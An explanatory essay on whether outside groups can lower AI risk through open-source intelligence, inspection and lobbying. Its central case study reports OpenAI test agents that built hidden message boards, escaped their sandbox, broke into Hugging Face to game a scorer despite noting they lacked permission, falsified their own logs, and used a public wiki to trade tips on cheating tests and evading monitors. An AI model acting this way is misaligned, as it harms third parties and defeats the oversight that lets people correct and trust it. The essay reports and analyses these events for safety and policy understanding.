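# Whether a small outside group can reduce the risk from an AI industry it cannot inspect

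## The outsiders, the industry and what separates them

A few companies do most of the research behind the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and they do it in private. Some people outside these companies believe the research could end in a catastrophe and want to make one less likely. They have no contacts inside the companies, no right to examine the work, and far less ability to do the research than the companies have. It is an open question whether they can change the risk at all. Campaigners have faced similar questions with carmakers, chemical firms, nuclear weapons programmes and virology laboratories, but most of the recent argument is about AI.

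An *outsider* is a person or group with no job at the AI companies, no authority over them and no privileged information from them. An *insider* is an employee of one of these companies. The companies that matter most are the *frontier developers*, which train the most capable models at any given time. (A model is the trained program at the core of an AI system.) They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

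Much of what outsiders want to know concerns *internal deployment*, a company's use of a model in its own operations, often before the public knows the model exists. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that the value of Anthropic's internal use of Claude, at the prices its customers pay, first exceeded its monthly spending on staff, excluding share-based pay, in April 2026. That value grew more than 250-fold between January and September. At Anthropic, Claude runs experiments, prepares training data and automates some of the safety audits. Outsiders know this only because US securities law required Anthropic to describe its business to investors before selling shares to the public. A *monitoring rule*, which would serve a different purpose from securities law, is a legal duty on a company to report on its research, open it to inspection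 or submit it to an audit.

### The pessimistic argument

The case that a small group of outsiders is powerless has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The group cannot see the research.
2. The group cannot do the research better than the industry does.
3. The group can therefore only ask governments to monitor the industry.
4. Governments cannot enforce monitoring.
5. So the group changes nothing.

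The sections below test each premise of the argument, which relies heavily on absolute words. The third premise doesn't follow from the second, because a group can be worse than a company at almost everything and still produce one method that the company lacks and would use, much as a small supplier can sell a part to a carmaker without being able to build a car. If that ever happens, "only" is false. The step from the fourth premise to the conclusion has a similar gap. A rule that is enforced against one violation in five is poor but still better than no rule, and some companies obey laws that nobody checks.

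If "cannot" becomes "usually cannot" throughout the argument, the conclusion weakens to "the group probably changes little". Someone who thinks the possible harm is enormous may find that a good enough reason to try. The premises also allow for the group making matters worse, a possibility the conclusion leaves out.

### Why some people expect a catastrophe, and why others do not

The main worry is that people could lose control of AI systems. Developers train a model rather than write its behaviour line by line, and training can leave it with aims that nobody intended, which researchers call misalignment. A misaligned system with enough skill might do great damage and resist correction, and the danger grows if AI systems build their own successors faster than people can check them. Small failures of control have already happened. In July 2026 autonomous OpenAI agents escaped from an internal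 test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as OpenAI acknowledged (Infobae, *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington*, 2026). Anthropic put misaligned behaviour by its own models first among the risk factors in the prospectus for its share sale (Mint, *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*). Sceptics fairly reply that a prospectus is a legal document in which a company has every reason to list whatever might go wrong; Anthropic listed 88 risks over 93 pages. They add that a break-in during a test is a security incident, and that predicting catastrophe from it means extrapolating beyond anything observed. The same research may also bring better medicine and cheaper goods, so delaying it could harm people too. Anthropic told investors that it expects its safety techniques to keep the risks of AI-built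 AI manageable, while the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the same document as playing the danger down. Despite this disagreement, a person who puts the chance of catastrophe at a few per cent has nearly as much reason to ask what outsiders can do as a person who puts it at half.

### The imbalance in figures

Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. OpenAI had about 4,500 in March 2026 and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Tetley (2026), citing the *Financial Times*. Revenue has grown much faster than staff. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports revenue of about $10 billion for OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026 and $17 billion for Anthropic.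 Neither made an operating profit that quarter, and OpenAI's operating loss of $10.9 billion exceeded its revenue. Investors have kept the industry supplied with cash despite these losses. Anthropic's share sale in November raised $81 billion, the most any company has ever raised in a share sale, according to NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026).

METR, a non-profit that tests how capable and how dangerous AI models are, is one of the best-funded outside groups. Its operating budget in 2025 was around $8.2 million, according to Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $7.7 million an hour, so METR's annual budget equals a little over an hour of that revenue. At a total cost of $200,000 per person, METR's budget would pay for about forty people.

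METR has since grown. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*. That is a large sum for a non-profit, but less than ten hours of Anthropic's revenue. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, although it uses free access to the companies' models. Most groups that worry about AI have far less money, and the people in the pessimistic argument may have no budget at all.

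The gap looks different in lobbying, where the sums are surprisingly small. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the Washington watchdog POGO, put federal lobbying by OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia at about $7.5 million for the third quarter of 2026, nearly 60% more than a year earlier. The companies' own filings add up to $5.79 million, with $2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI. Infobae attributes the difference to the companies' accounting methods. The older technology companies spend more. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), and Google regularly spends over $3 million, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*.

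These figures exclude donations to election campaigns and cover many issues besides safety. Anthropic's filing lists child protection, chip exports and the electricity bills of data centres, and OpenAI's includes copyright. POGO acknowledges that some of the companies favour more oversight, so the spending does not all serve the same aim.

Since the start of 2024, the three companies have spent about $37 million on federal lobbying, roughly half of what METR raised in six months. But METR raised its money for research, and US tax law limits how much a charity may spend on lobbying, so it could not use those funds to outspend them. A few rich donors could match what the companies now spend, but that probably wouldn't help for long. Anthropic earns enough to cover its quarterly lobbying in about 15 minutes and could easily afford to spend ten times as much.

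### Four things outsiders may lack

Outsiders may be short of information, expertise, authority or money. Each shortage stops their work at a different point, which people often obscure by grouping all four as "power".

Without information about what a company is doing, an outside group cannot tell which practices are dangerous, or when. It may campaign against a model that the company has already replaced internally, and it usually has to experiment on weaker models than insiders use. A leak or a legal disclosure can reveal a missing fact overnight.

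A group needs expertise to turn a fact into a demand that would work if someone met it. It might learn that a company skipped a safety test and still not know whether the test was any good. Governments have this difficulty too. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, argued in a debate published by Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, that officials often do not know which questions to ask and need the industry's knowledge to regulate well. Nathan Leamer, who runs a group tied to a pro-AI political fund, went further, calling it a dangerous fantasy to keep the builders at arm's length. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence on government, replied in effect that officials should collect the companies' information and then write the rules themselves. To do that, officials need someone to explain what the information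 means. If only the companies can explain it, Leamer is right that officials cannot keep them at arm's length. An outsider with technical knowledge is therefore more useful to a legislator than one would expect from the staff figures.

Some evidence suggests that this matters more than money. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024 about how the industry influences US policy. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials think about, came up in 15 of the interviews, direct advocacy in 13 and the management of information in 9. Most of the experts did not think the industry had already captured US policy, in the sense of bending it against the public interest. They mainly feared weak regulation, or none. The sample is small and the interviews are nearly three years old, so the exact counts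 deserve little weight. But the ranking fits the modest lobbying figures, since a company that shapes how officials understand a problem has less need to spend money on lobbying them.

Authority is the power to order an inspection, impose a fine or stop a project. Outsiders lack it by definition and can't get it directly from any amount of the other three, so they have to find someone who holds it. Money mostly determines how long a group can keep going and on how many fronts. A group needs it to pay researchers, rent the chips for an experiment, or still send someone to the hearings in the third year of a bill. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which the industry hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI issues in 2023.

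Real groups rarely lack all four. A legislator has authority but often little expertise, and a wealthy donor may have only money. METR has expertise and, at certain companies, some information. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR among four organisations that would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. An organisation doing this is no longer strictly an outsider to OpenAI, though it still cannot order OpenAI to do anything. The pessimistic argument is about people further from the companies, who start with none of the four.

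### From effort to risk

A group's effort reduces the risk only if it causes three events in order. Someone with power over the research makes a different decision than they otherwise would have, the industry changes its behaviour as a result, and that change lowers the risk.

Suppose a group campaigns for a monitoring rule and the legislature passes it. The campaign made a difference only if the rule would otherwise have failed or been weaker. A legislator who had already made up her mind may still thank the campaigners, so her thanks don't show that they changed her vote. Even if the campaign did get the rule passed, the companies could file the new reports and carry on as before, or move the work somewhere the rule doesn't apply. Full compliance may not reduce the risk either, because the rule may cover a practice that was never the dangerous one, or a less careful competitor may take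 over the work that the monitored company gives up.

The same chain of events applies to a group that does not work through government. If it invents a cheap way to detect misbehaving AI agents, the person with power is whoever at the company decides to install it. The change in behaviour is the daily use of the method, and the risk falls only if the method catches failures that the company would have missed. The two routes differ in their weakest point. A campaign for a law can stall for years at the first event, while a free and convenient tool may get through the first two quickly but then detect little. A later calculation will estimate the likelihood of each event and of all three together.

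### Ten people inside, or none

Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has described a situation slightly better than the outsider's. He imagines an AI company in a great hurry that occasionally talks about AI risk but does not take misalignment seriously, though ten of its employees do. They have little political capital and can continue their work only as long as the company finds it easier to let them than to fire them. Whatever they install must therefore use few resources and not slow down their colleagues. Shlegeris sometimes pictures them with about 3% of the company's computing power, which they could use to gather evidence of danger, put safeguards on the company's own AI agents and study how to make later models trustworthy. He thinks ten thoughtful people could reduce the risk substantially.

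Other researchers found this too hopeful. One critic argued that ten people in a company of a thousand would get closer to 0.3% of the compute than 3%, though he thought they could do useful work even with that little. His larger objection was that almost every useful safeguard disrupts other people's work. He thought a likely exception was reviewing the records of internal deployments afterwards, when nobody is waiting for the result. Another worry was that the company might isolate its teams from one another, so that the ten never learn what the riskiest project is doing.

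Even if the critics' numbers are right, the ten can read the records of what the company's agents did last night and switch on any monitor they write. No outsider can do either, however skilled. But the company cannot fire an outsider, who has signed no confidentiality agreement and can offer the same work to every developer at once. Outsiders can also help the ten, who have a whole company to watch and little time to invent methods, by developing methods on publicly available models and handing them over finished. In that case the first event in the chain takes little effort to bring about, because someone with a little power already wants to act and lacks only the means.

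A company with no such employees is a much harder case. Nobody there has a reason to try a finished method unless it also makes the product better or cheaper, and nobody recognises a warning as one. The outsider then has to change the minds of leaders who dismiss the danger, or find someone with power over them, such as a legislature, a court or a large customer. The third premise of the pessimistic argument, that a group can only turn to governments, is nearly true of this company but plainly too strong for the company with ten such employees. Outsiders often cannot tell which kind of company they are dealing with, because they cannot see employees who keep quiet to protect their jobs.

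## What outsiders can learn without inspecting

The pessimistic argument's premise, that a small group cannot see the research, is close to true of what happens on a frontier developer's own machines. But research on this scale also needs land, electricity, chips and staff, and many of the finished models go on sale. An outsider can therefore learn a fair amount about how much research a company does, and rather less about what the research is. Analysts call drawing conclusions from public material *open-source intelligence*.

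### From a power supply to a training run

A large data centre is easy to spot unless its owner tries to hide it. Satellite images show the halls, the cooling plant and the substation, and a series of images shows how fast construction is going. Planning files and air-quality permits often state how much power a site may use or generate. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a non-profit group of lawyers, photographed xAI's data centre in Memphis from the air and counted 35 gas turbines, although the company had applied for permits for 15. But satellite and aerial images don't show equipment under a roof, and a permit gives only the maximum power a site may use, which it may not reach for years.

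Suppose a site's permits allow it 300 megawatts. An analyst can use that figure to estimate the site's *compute*, the computing work available for training, in four steps. The other figures are round assumptions based on manufacturers' specifications.

1. Cooling and electrical losses take about a sixth of the power, which leaves 250 megawatts for the computers.
2. Nvidia's H100, a chip that many developers bought in 2023 and 2024, draws 700 watts, or about 1.4 kilowatts with its share of the server, network and storage. The site has room for about 180,000 of them.
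3. An H100 can do at most about 10^15 arithmetic operations a second, and a large training run achieves perhaps 40% of that. Together the chips do about 7.2 × 10^19 operations a second.
4. Over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, that comes to about 5.6 × 10^26 operations.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. This site could perform that many in under two days.

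The weakest assumption is the type of chip. Nvidia's later Blackwell chips need about 2 kilowatts each with their overheads and do about 2.5 times the work of an H100. The same 250 megawatts would then run 125,000 chips, or about 310,000 *H100-equivalents*. Over the 90 days, a site half full of H100s running at 30% of their maximum would perform about 2 × 10^26 operations, and one full of Blackwell chips running at 45% would perform about 1.1 × 10^27. This fivefold range is still narrow enough to distinguish a site that could train a frontier model from one that could not.

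Overhead imagery leaves out nearly everything a safety campaigner wants to know. The company may be using the site to train one model or twenty, serve customers, or run its own agents. Even an analyst who somehow learned that the company was testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model could not tell from the images whether the test was properly sealed off from the internet.

Outsiders can check the total against chip sales. If a chipmaker reports $30 billion of sales in a quarter and the average price is about $30,000, it sold about a million chips. It is harder to tell where the chips went, because Nvidia identifies its largest direct customers only by letters in its accounts, and many of those customers build servers for someone else or rent the chips out. Google also designs its own chips, which do not appear in Nvidia's sales.

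### What the companies put out

Anyone with an account can test a public model, for example by giving it a hundred hacking exercises and counting the successes. The score is a lower bound on the model's ability, because a more skilful tester might get a higher score from the same model, and because the developer can switch off the public version's safeguards. A worrying model may not be on sale at all, which is a larger problem. The model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release and only a few of its staff used. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was a commercial product, but it ran with reduced safeguards in the test. Outsiders could not have tested the prototype, and testing the product would not have shown them how it behaved with reduced safeguards.

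Companies' safety reports contain results that no outsider could produce. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that when OpenAI introduced its Astra model in September 2026, its evaluations had found a substantial decline in how much the model's written reasoning reveals about possible misbehaviour. A company gains little by publishing such a finding, which is a reason to believe it. But the company also chooses which tests to run and which failures to mention, and a reader has no way to notice an omission.

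An outsider can at least measure how much the companies publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether they disclose their training data and the compute they used. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in May 2024 to 41 in the December 2025 edition. The researchers made the indicators harder between those editions, so the drop is not entirely due to growing secrecy. In the 2025 edition IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. The scores have little to do with danger, since IBM ranks well above xAI and Midjourney but does not train the most capable models.

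The AI Safety Index assesses safety more directly. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes the index and has a panel of experts grade companies on 35 indicators in six areas. In December 2025 the panel gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. None of the other five companies did better than a D. The experts worked mostly from public material and the companies' answers to a survey, so a developer that documents its good practices poorly could get a worse grade than it deserves. Both editions predate the events of 2026.

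Job advertisements and research papers reveal more about a company's plans than about its results. Several new job openings in one speciality can reveal a priority months before a product does, though companies keep advertisements vague and stop publishing whatever they think competitors could use. OpenAI trained its prototype partly for persistence and for collaboration between agents. A careful reader of its job advertisements might have guessed that aim, but could not have learned from them that the agents would also collaborate where nobody had allowed it.

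### The model access gap

Outsiders who rely on public models also have worse tools than insiders. The difference between the best model insiders can use and the best one outsiders can use is the *model access gap*. *Model access for third-parties*, an essay from mid-2026, attributes it mainly to models that companies never release. At the end of June, the strongest internal models were not for sale, and hardly any outside safety researchers could use them. Other models reach the public late. The essay predicted that public models would trail the best internal ones by three to six months, and that the delay would grow as governments became more involved in release decisions. Even when a model is on sale, high prices and usage limits can keep outsiders from running it as heavily as insiders do.

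Safeguards are another cause, though a disputed one. The author did not think they were hindering outside researchers, but several researchers replied that they were. One said the restrictions on hacking were a serious obstacle to research on controlling AI systems, and another said Anthropic's Fable model often refused ordinary strategy work. Hugging Face had the same trouble in July when it tried to analyse the attack on its own servers. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the commercial models it tried first refused to read the attackers' commands because their filters could not tell a defender from an attacker, so the company used GLM-5.2, an openly available Chinese model.

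Outsiders often cannot *fine-tune* a model (train it further on their own examples) either. The author considered this a small handicap for people who use AI to speed up their work. A commenter pointed out that it matters much more to people who study the models themselves, because they may need to retrain a model or look at its internal workings.

How much a delay matters depends on how fast the models improve. The essay illustrates this with figures from the AI Futures model, a mathematical forecast of AI progress. The figures show how many times faster software research goes with AI than without it.

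| Month in the forecast | Insiders | Outsiders three months behind | Outsiders six months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 | about 2 | about 1.5 |
| February 2029 | 84 | 9 | 3.3 |
| May 2029 | 1,700 | 84 | 9 |

A forecast that assumes AI will greatly speed up its own development estimates that a three-month delay would make insiders about 1.4 times as fast as outsiders in June 2028. By May 2029, the same delay would make them 20 times as fast, and a six-month delay about 190 times. The author thinks these figures overstate the gap, because outsiders do much work that AI accelerates less than software. The reasoning behind the figures is sounder than the figures themselves. If progress accelerates, a fixed delay puts outsiders further behind each year, and if it does not, the delay remains a nuisance, as it was before 2026. The author also gave a chance of perhaps 10% that the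 models then awaiting release would be the last generation on general sale. By September, OpenAI was releasing Astra.

### Searching for AI systems out of control

Most of the methods above track the industry's size and skill. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, asked whether open-source intelligence could also detect an AI system that had slipped out of human control. They reviewed the literature, interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, nuclear non-proliferation and human rights investigation, and listed 12 observable traces. They considered two ways of losing control. An agent might escape and acquire its own resources, or an agent that an institution had properly installed might gradually exceed what its operators intended.

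Only two of the traces rated high for both feasibility and value. One is the conversations that users post online when an AI system deceives or defies them. The Loss of Control Observatory, run by a British think tank, had already documented hundreds of incidents from such posts. The other is work out of proportion to its purpose, such as an agent using the skills of a state intelligence service on a trivial task. Round-the-clock activity at inhuman speed rated low in value because it is easy to imitate.

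The paper's three priorities are the posted conversations, unexpected connections or copies of an AI system on other computers, and differences between what a system tells its operators and what it does. Judging by the paper, an outside group could start studying the posted conversations immediately. Finding unexpected connections or copies is less promising, because Bollinger and colleagues rate its feasibility as low unless regulators obtain private data. They call network traffic to the few cloud companies that run frontier models the most reliable place to look, but they also say that the people who monitor AI safety cannot see this traffic, although the cloud companies can. If a developer runs its agents on its own machines, the traffic may stay on its premises.

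Bollinger and colleagues conclude that detecting a loss of control is partly feasible. They concede that open sources alone cannot detect one as it happens, or with high confidence, and that their framework had not been tested against any confirmed case. They published the framework on 23 June 2026, and eighteen days later OpenAI's agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

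OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, to measure how dangerous its models could be. In each task, an agent has to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and bring back a hidden code, the *flag*, as proof. The agents worked on separate virtual computers without internet access and could fetch software packages only through Artifactory, a storage program on OpenAI's own network. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model.

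The trouble started two months earlier, in training. On 12 May an agent that lacked a file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Others found the note and added their own, and Artifactory became a message board. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, and around then a team at OpenAI saw some of this. On 26 June agents obtained administrator rights. The next day a security alert led staff to these agents, which were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a route into the network, but the staff on call let the test continue. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory and took it down. The security team closed the holes it knew about, and the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the people in charge of the response had not grasped what the message board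 meant.

The agents built a new board on 8 July by writing messages into the names of folders. About 1,200 of them used it over the next five days and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would reject a flag obtained that way. So they looked for a way to learn about the scoring program or to deceive it, and some thought they might find one on Hugging Face.

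On 10 July an agent found 14 sets of Hugging Face login details that users had left exposed on the internet. The next day agents uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's servers leak secrets, and soon afterwards they ran their own commands there. In less than 13 hours they went from a single server process to administrator-level control over several clusters of machines. They ran code on 41 server processes and copied four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part, and some noted in their reasoning that they had no permission for this but carried on. OpenAI's version of the scoring program did not check how an agent had obtained the flag, so the attack did not improve their scores.

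Hugging Face detected the intrusion first, through its own monitoring, which uses AI to sort security alerts, and shut the attackers out. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement and published an account on 16 July, without knowing whose model had attacked it. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions.

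OpenAI read the announcement and wrote to Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, asking whether its data was safe. Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents had turned back to the company's own systems, where they gained control of a research cluster on 19 July and set off an alert. Staff investigating the alert on 20 July found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them during its own response and had found OpenAI's Artifactory address in its investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned it was responsible. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

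OpenAI therefore learned a week after the break-in ended that its own agents were responsible. *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, dates the first contact between the companies to about 20 July, which matches OpenAI's account if the customer enquiry of 17 July does not count as contact. Fifteen state attorneys general later asked OpenAI to preserve its records.

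### Fifteen thousand edits in public view

OpenAI's July and August accounts did not mention that its agents had spent about two months using a public website to trade tips on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. The website, DseWiki, is an almost abandoned German programming site that anyone can edit. The Nightingale collective, an independent group of researchers, used the site's own records to work out what had happened, and counted more than 15,000 edits by agents. Roughly half of the user accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as OpenAIResearcher.

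The agents began posting on 24 May, according to Willison's timeline, and by 2 June a human moderator was deleting their pages as spam. They made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June and stopped abruptly on 22 June. The Nightingale researchers think OpenAI's staff shut them down, because the site had visits from addresses linked to OpenAI shortly before. The public did not learn of the incident until Reuters reported it in September. Unnamed employees told Reuters that the company had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI confirmed the incident and promised a framework for disclosing such cases, but denied that its lawyers had pressed anyone.

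After the story came out, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the Nightingale data to his own AI agent and had it search the web for the same odd names and phrases. Within days, he and other volunteers had found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, including one for a high-school chemistry class, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Bollinger and colleagues had given this kind of fingerprinting only a middling rating. It found sites with little effort, but most had only a handful of posts, and the volunteers usually could not tell which company's agents had written them.

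Databases of AI incidents are a poor substitute for this work. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that builds incident reports from news stories, with summaries written by AI. It has two entries for the wiki episode. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates it to spring 2024, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates its start to May 2023. Both years are wrong, so anyone who used the monitor to study trends could count one event twice and misdate it both times.

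### Whether inspectors would have seen more

The first message board lasted from 12 May to 5 July, so an inspector who visited once a month and read Artifactory's files would have had at least one chance to find it. The attack was much easier to miss, because a two-day visit on random dates in July would have had about a one-in-eight chance of overlapping with the three days from 11 to 13 July.

An inspector would have needed to do more than find the board, because OpenAI's own staff had already found it. Some saw it in May and others looked into it in June, but nobody with the power to stop the tests understood what it meant. An inspector whose only job was to look for misbehaving agents, and who had no test to finish, might have raised the alarm, though this is a guess. The main thing an inspector could have added is a second way for a warning to reach the company's leaders.

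The review by METR and Redwood Research gives some idea of what inspectors can do with good access. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 full transcripts of the agents' work. They found that agents had learned to falsify the record of their own commands, which matters for any inspection that relies on logs. About 7% of the transcripts they checked contained small falsifications. The transcripts were so long that the researchers had to have AI agents do much of the reading, and they describe these agents as often unreliable. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential details from their report. The later attack on OpenAI's own systems was out of scope.

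Publication let people with no access go further. Graber (2026), in *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety*, used the published record to build a mathematical model of an agent's decision to attack. In simplified notation, no agent attacks unless it thinks the probability that the scoring program checks its methods is higher than h / (h + s + c). Here h is the danger the agent sees in attacking, s is how far one attacker can alter the record of its methods, and c is how far the whole group can. If h and s are both 1 and c is 2, the threshold is 25%. The first version did not fit the data, so Graber refined it in stages. He could not test whether orders from a few leading agents drove the others to attack, because the published data does not show which agents received orders, or when. METR or OpenAI could supply that information by adding one column to a table.

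Outsiders with no right to inspect made two of the main discoveries. Hugging Face caught the intrusion before OpenAI knew of it, and the Nightingale researchers exposed the wiki. In both cases the agents had left OpenAI's network and written to someone else's computers. HiddenLayer, a security firm, could study the attack from material that the agents had stored in public folders on Hugging Face. By contrast, outsiders learned of the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own research cluster from OpenAI.

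The wiki also gave outsiders a chance to raise the alarm early. On 2 June, more than five weeks before the intrusion, a moderator was deleting the agents' posts by hand, and someone who recognised them could have written to OpenAI or to a newspaper. A private letter to OpenAI might have achieved little. If the Nightingale researchers are right, OpenAI had traced the wiki activity to its own agents by 22 June and was still running the hacking tests in July.

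## How a small group gets a monitoring law passed

A law is harder for a company to ignore than a letter from an outside group, so most groups that worry about AI eventually ask a legislature for a monitoring rule. Most campaigns fail at this stage because the legislature does nothing, but the pessimistic argument starts with enforcement.

### Five steps and what they cost

A campaign usually has to get a legislator's attention, give her a draft, find allies, survive the opposition, and wait for an event that makes other legislators want to act.

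Lawmakers' attention is easier to get than one might expect. García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes briefing more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, usually with one colleague. She works for ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against *superintelligence*, meaning AI systems powerful enough to escape human control. García Martínez found that members of Parliament typically have three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and that some members of the House of Lords have none. Few people in these offices have time to read about AI, so a free hour with someone who has done the reading is useful to them.

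Drafting the bill is also inexpensive. It might take a lawyer and a technical adviser a few weeks, and it saves the legislator's small staff from having to define a frontier model. A bill does better with a co-sponsor from another party, or with the backing of a parents' group or a trade union. Finding these allies mostly takes time, because campaigners have to hold a lot of meetings.

Money starts to matter when a company opposes the bill. A company whose plans are threatened can send lobbyists to every committee that handles the bill, and the campaigners have to answer them each time. Election spending makes the campaign more expensive still. Somebody also has to pay the staff between one failed bill and the next. Three people can manage the early steps about as well as a hundred can, but they may run out of money long before the last step.

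### How often lobbying changes anything

For *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) drew organisations at random from US lobbying records, with more weight on the most active ones. They asked a lobbyist at each which federal issue he or she had worked on most recently. This gave them 98 issues, ranging from trade with China to the fees of social workers in nursing homes. Accounts of lobbying tend to focus on famous fights, which are unusual almost by definition, and the random sample avoided that bias. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed every issue for about four years.

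Nothing had changed on 68 of the 98 issues after two years, or on 58 of them after four. When policy did change, the change was usually significant, with 27 significant changes and 13 modest ones. Lobbyists had worked on most of the issues before the study began and were still working on them afterwards, so it is fairly normal for a campaign to have achieved nothing by its third year.

Money was a poor predictor of who won. The side that spent more on lobbying got its way 52% of the time, and the side that gave more to election campaigns did so 47% of the time. Neither rate differs reliably from chance. Baumgartner and colleagues explain this mainly by the make-up of the sides. Rich and poor groups often want the same outcome, and a rich group that pushes for change tends to provoke another rich group into resisting it. Only 19 issues had a large imbalance of resources. The richer side wanted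 change on 12 of them and got some on 5. On the other 7, it wanted to keep things as they were and lost only once.

The second result is the discouraging one for AI campaigners, although seven cases are very few. A statistical model of all the issues gives a less stark result. A side that wanted change had a 17% chance of getting something within two years if it was in the poorest fifth relative to its opponents, and a 32% chance if it was in the richest fifth. The president's position mattered more, with the chance of change falling from 24% to 6% if his administration defended the existing policy.

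One of the 98 issues was a proposal to let manufacturers produce generic AIDS drugs for Africa. ACT UP, a protest group with no lobbyists and, by its own account, no paid staff, supported it, as did many other citizen groups. The drug companies' trade association, one of the most powerful lobbies in Washington, opposed it. Congress dropped the proposal from a trade bill, and President Clinton then put it into effect by executive order. ACT UP would have lost without an ally who held authority.

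The study predates the 2010 court rulings that allowed unlimited outside spending on US elections. It also starts from the policies in place in 1999, which earlier lobbying had already shaped. The Cato Institute's review adds that money lets a group compete but does not buy victory, and that the concerns of the poor hardly appear on the agenda. A small group's hardest task may be getting its issue onto a list like the one Baumgartner and colleagues sampled.

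### What a briefing or a phone call does

The effect of lobbying is hard to measure because lobbyists choose whom to visit and when. If they mostly visit legislators who already agree with them, meetings will correlate with friendly votes even when the meetings change nothing. If they spend most when they face a strong opponent, higher spending will correlate with defeat. Legislators also hear from their staff, constituents, the press and one another, so, as the Scholars Strategy Network's *How Do Lobbyists Influence Bills in State Legislatures?* points out, nobody can easily tell which information influenced them.

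An experiment avoids part of this problem by choosing at random which legislators to contact. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four such experiments, run with real lobbyists in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018. The first most closely resembles the situation of a small outside group. The lobbyist was a disabled veteran who had once been an intern in the legislature and now campaigned on veterans' issues. He briefed some legislators in person, each on four bills chosen at random from sixteen. A member of the legislature's own staff gave the same information to other legislators, and a third group got no briefing.

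The veteran met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him, but they co-sponsored 13.5% of the bills he briefed them on, compared with 16.3% among legislators who got no briefing. The figure for the staff member's legislators was 26.7%, partly because he happened to draw more popular bills. After correcting for this, Camp and colleagues estimated his effect at about 4 percentage points and found no reliable effect for the veteran. The other three experiments tested emails in which professional lobbyists for colleges asked legislators to tweet support for spending programmes. The emails had no measurable effect, but hardly any legislators in any group tweeted, so these experiments could have missed a small effect.

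Phone calls from voters did better. *Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Cole, 2015) reports an experiment run with a non-profit that wanted Michigan to require anti-bullying policies in schools. Callers rang constituents of randomly chosen legislators, told them about a boy who had killed himself after an assault by older students, and offered to connect them immediately to their legislator's office. Each chosen legislator was meant to receive 22, 33 or 65 calls over two weeks. The calls raised the probability that a legislator would vote for the bill by about 12 percentage points.

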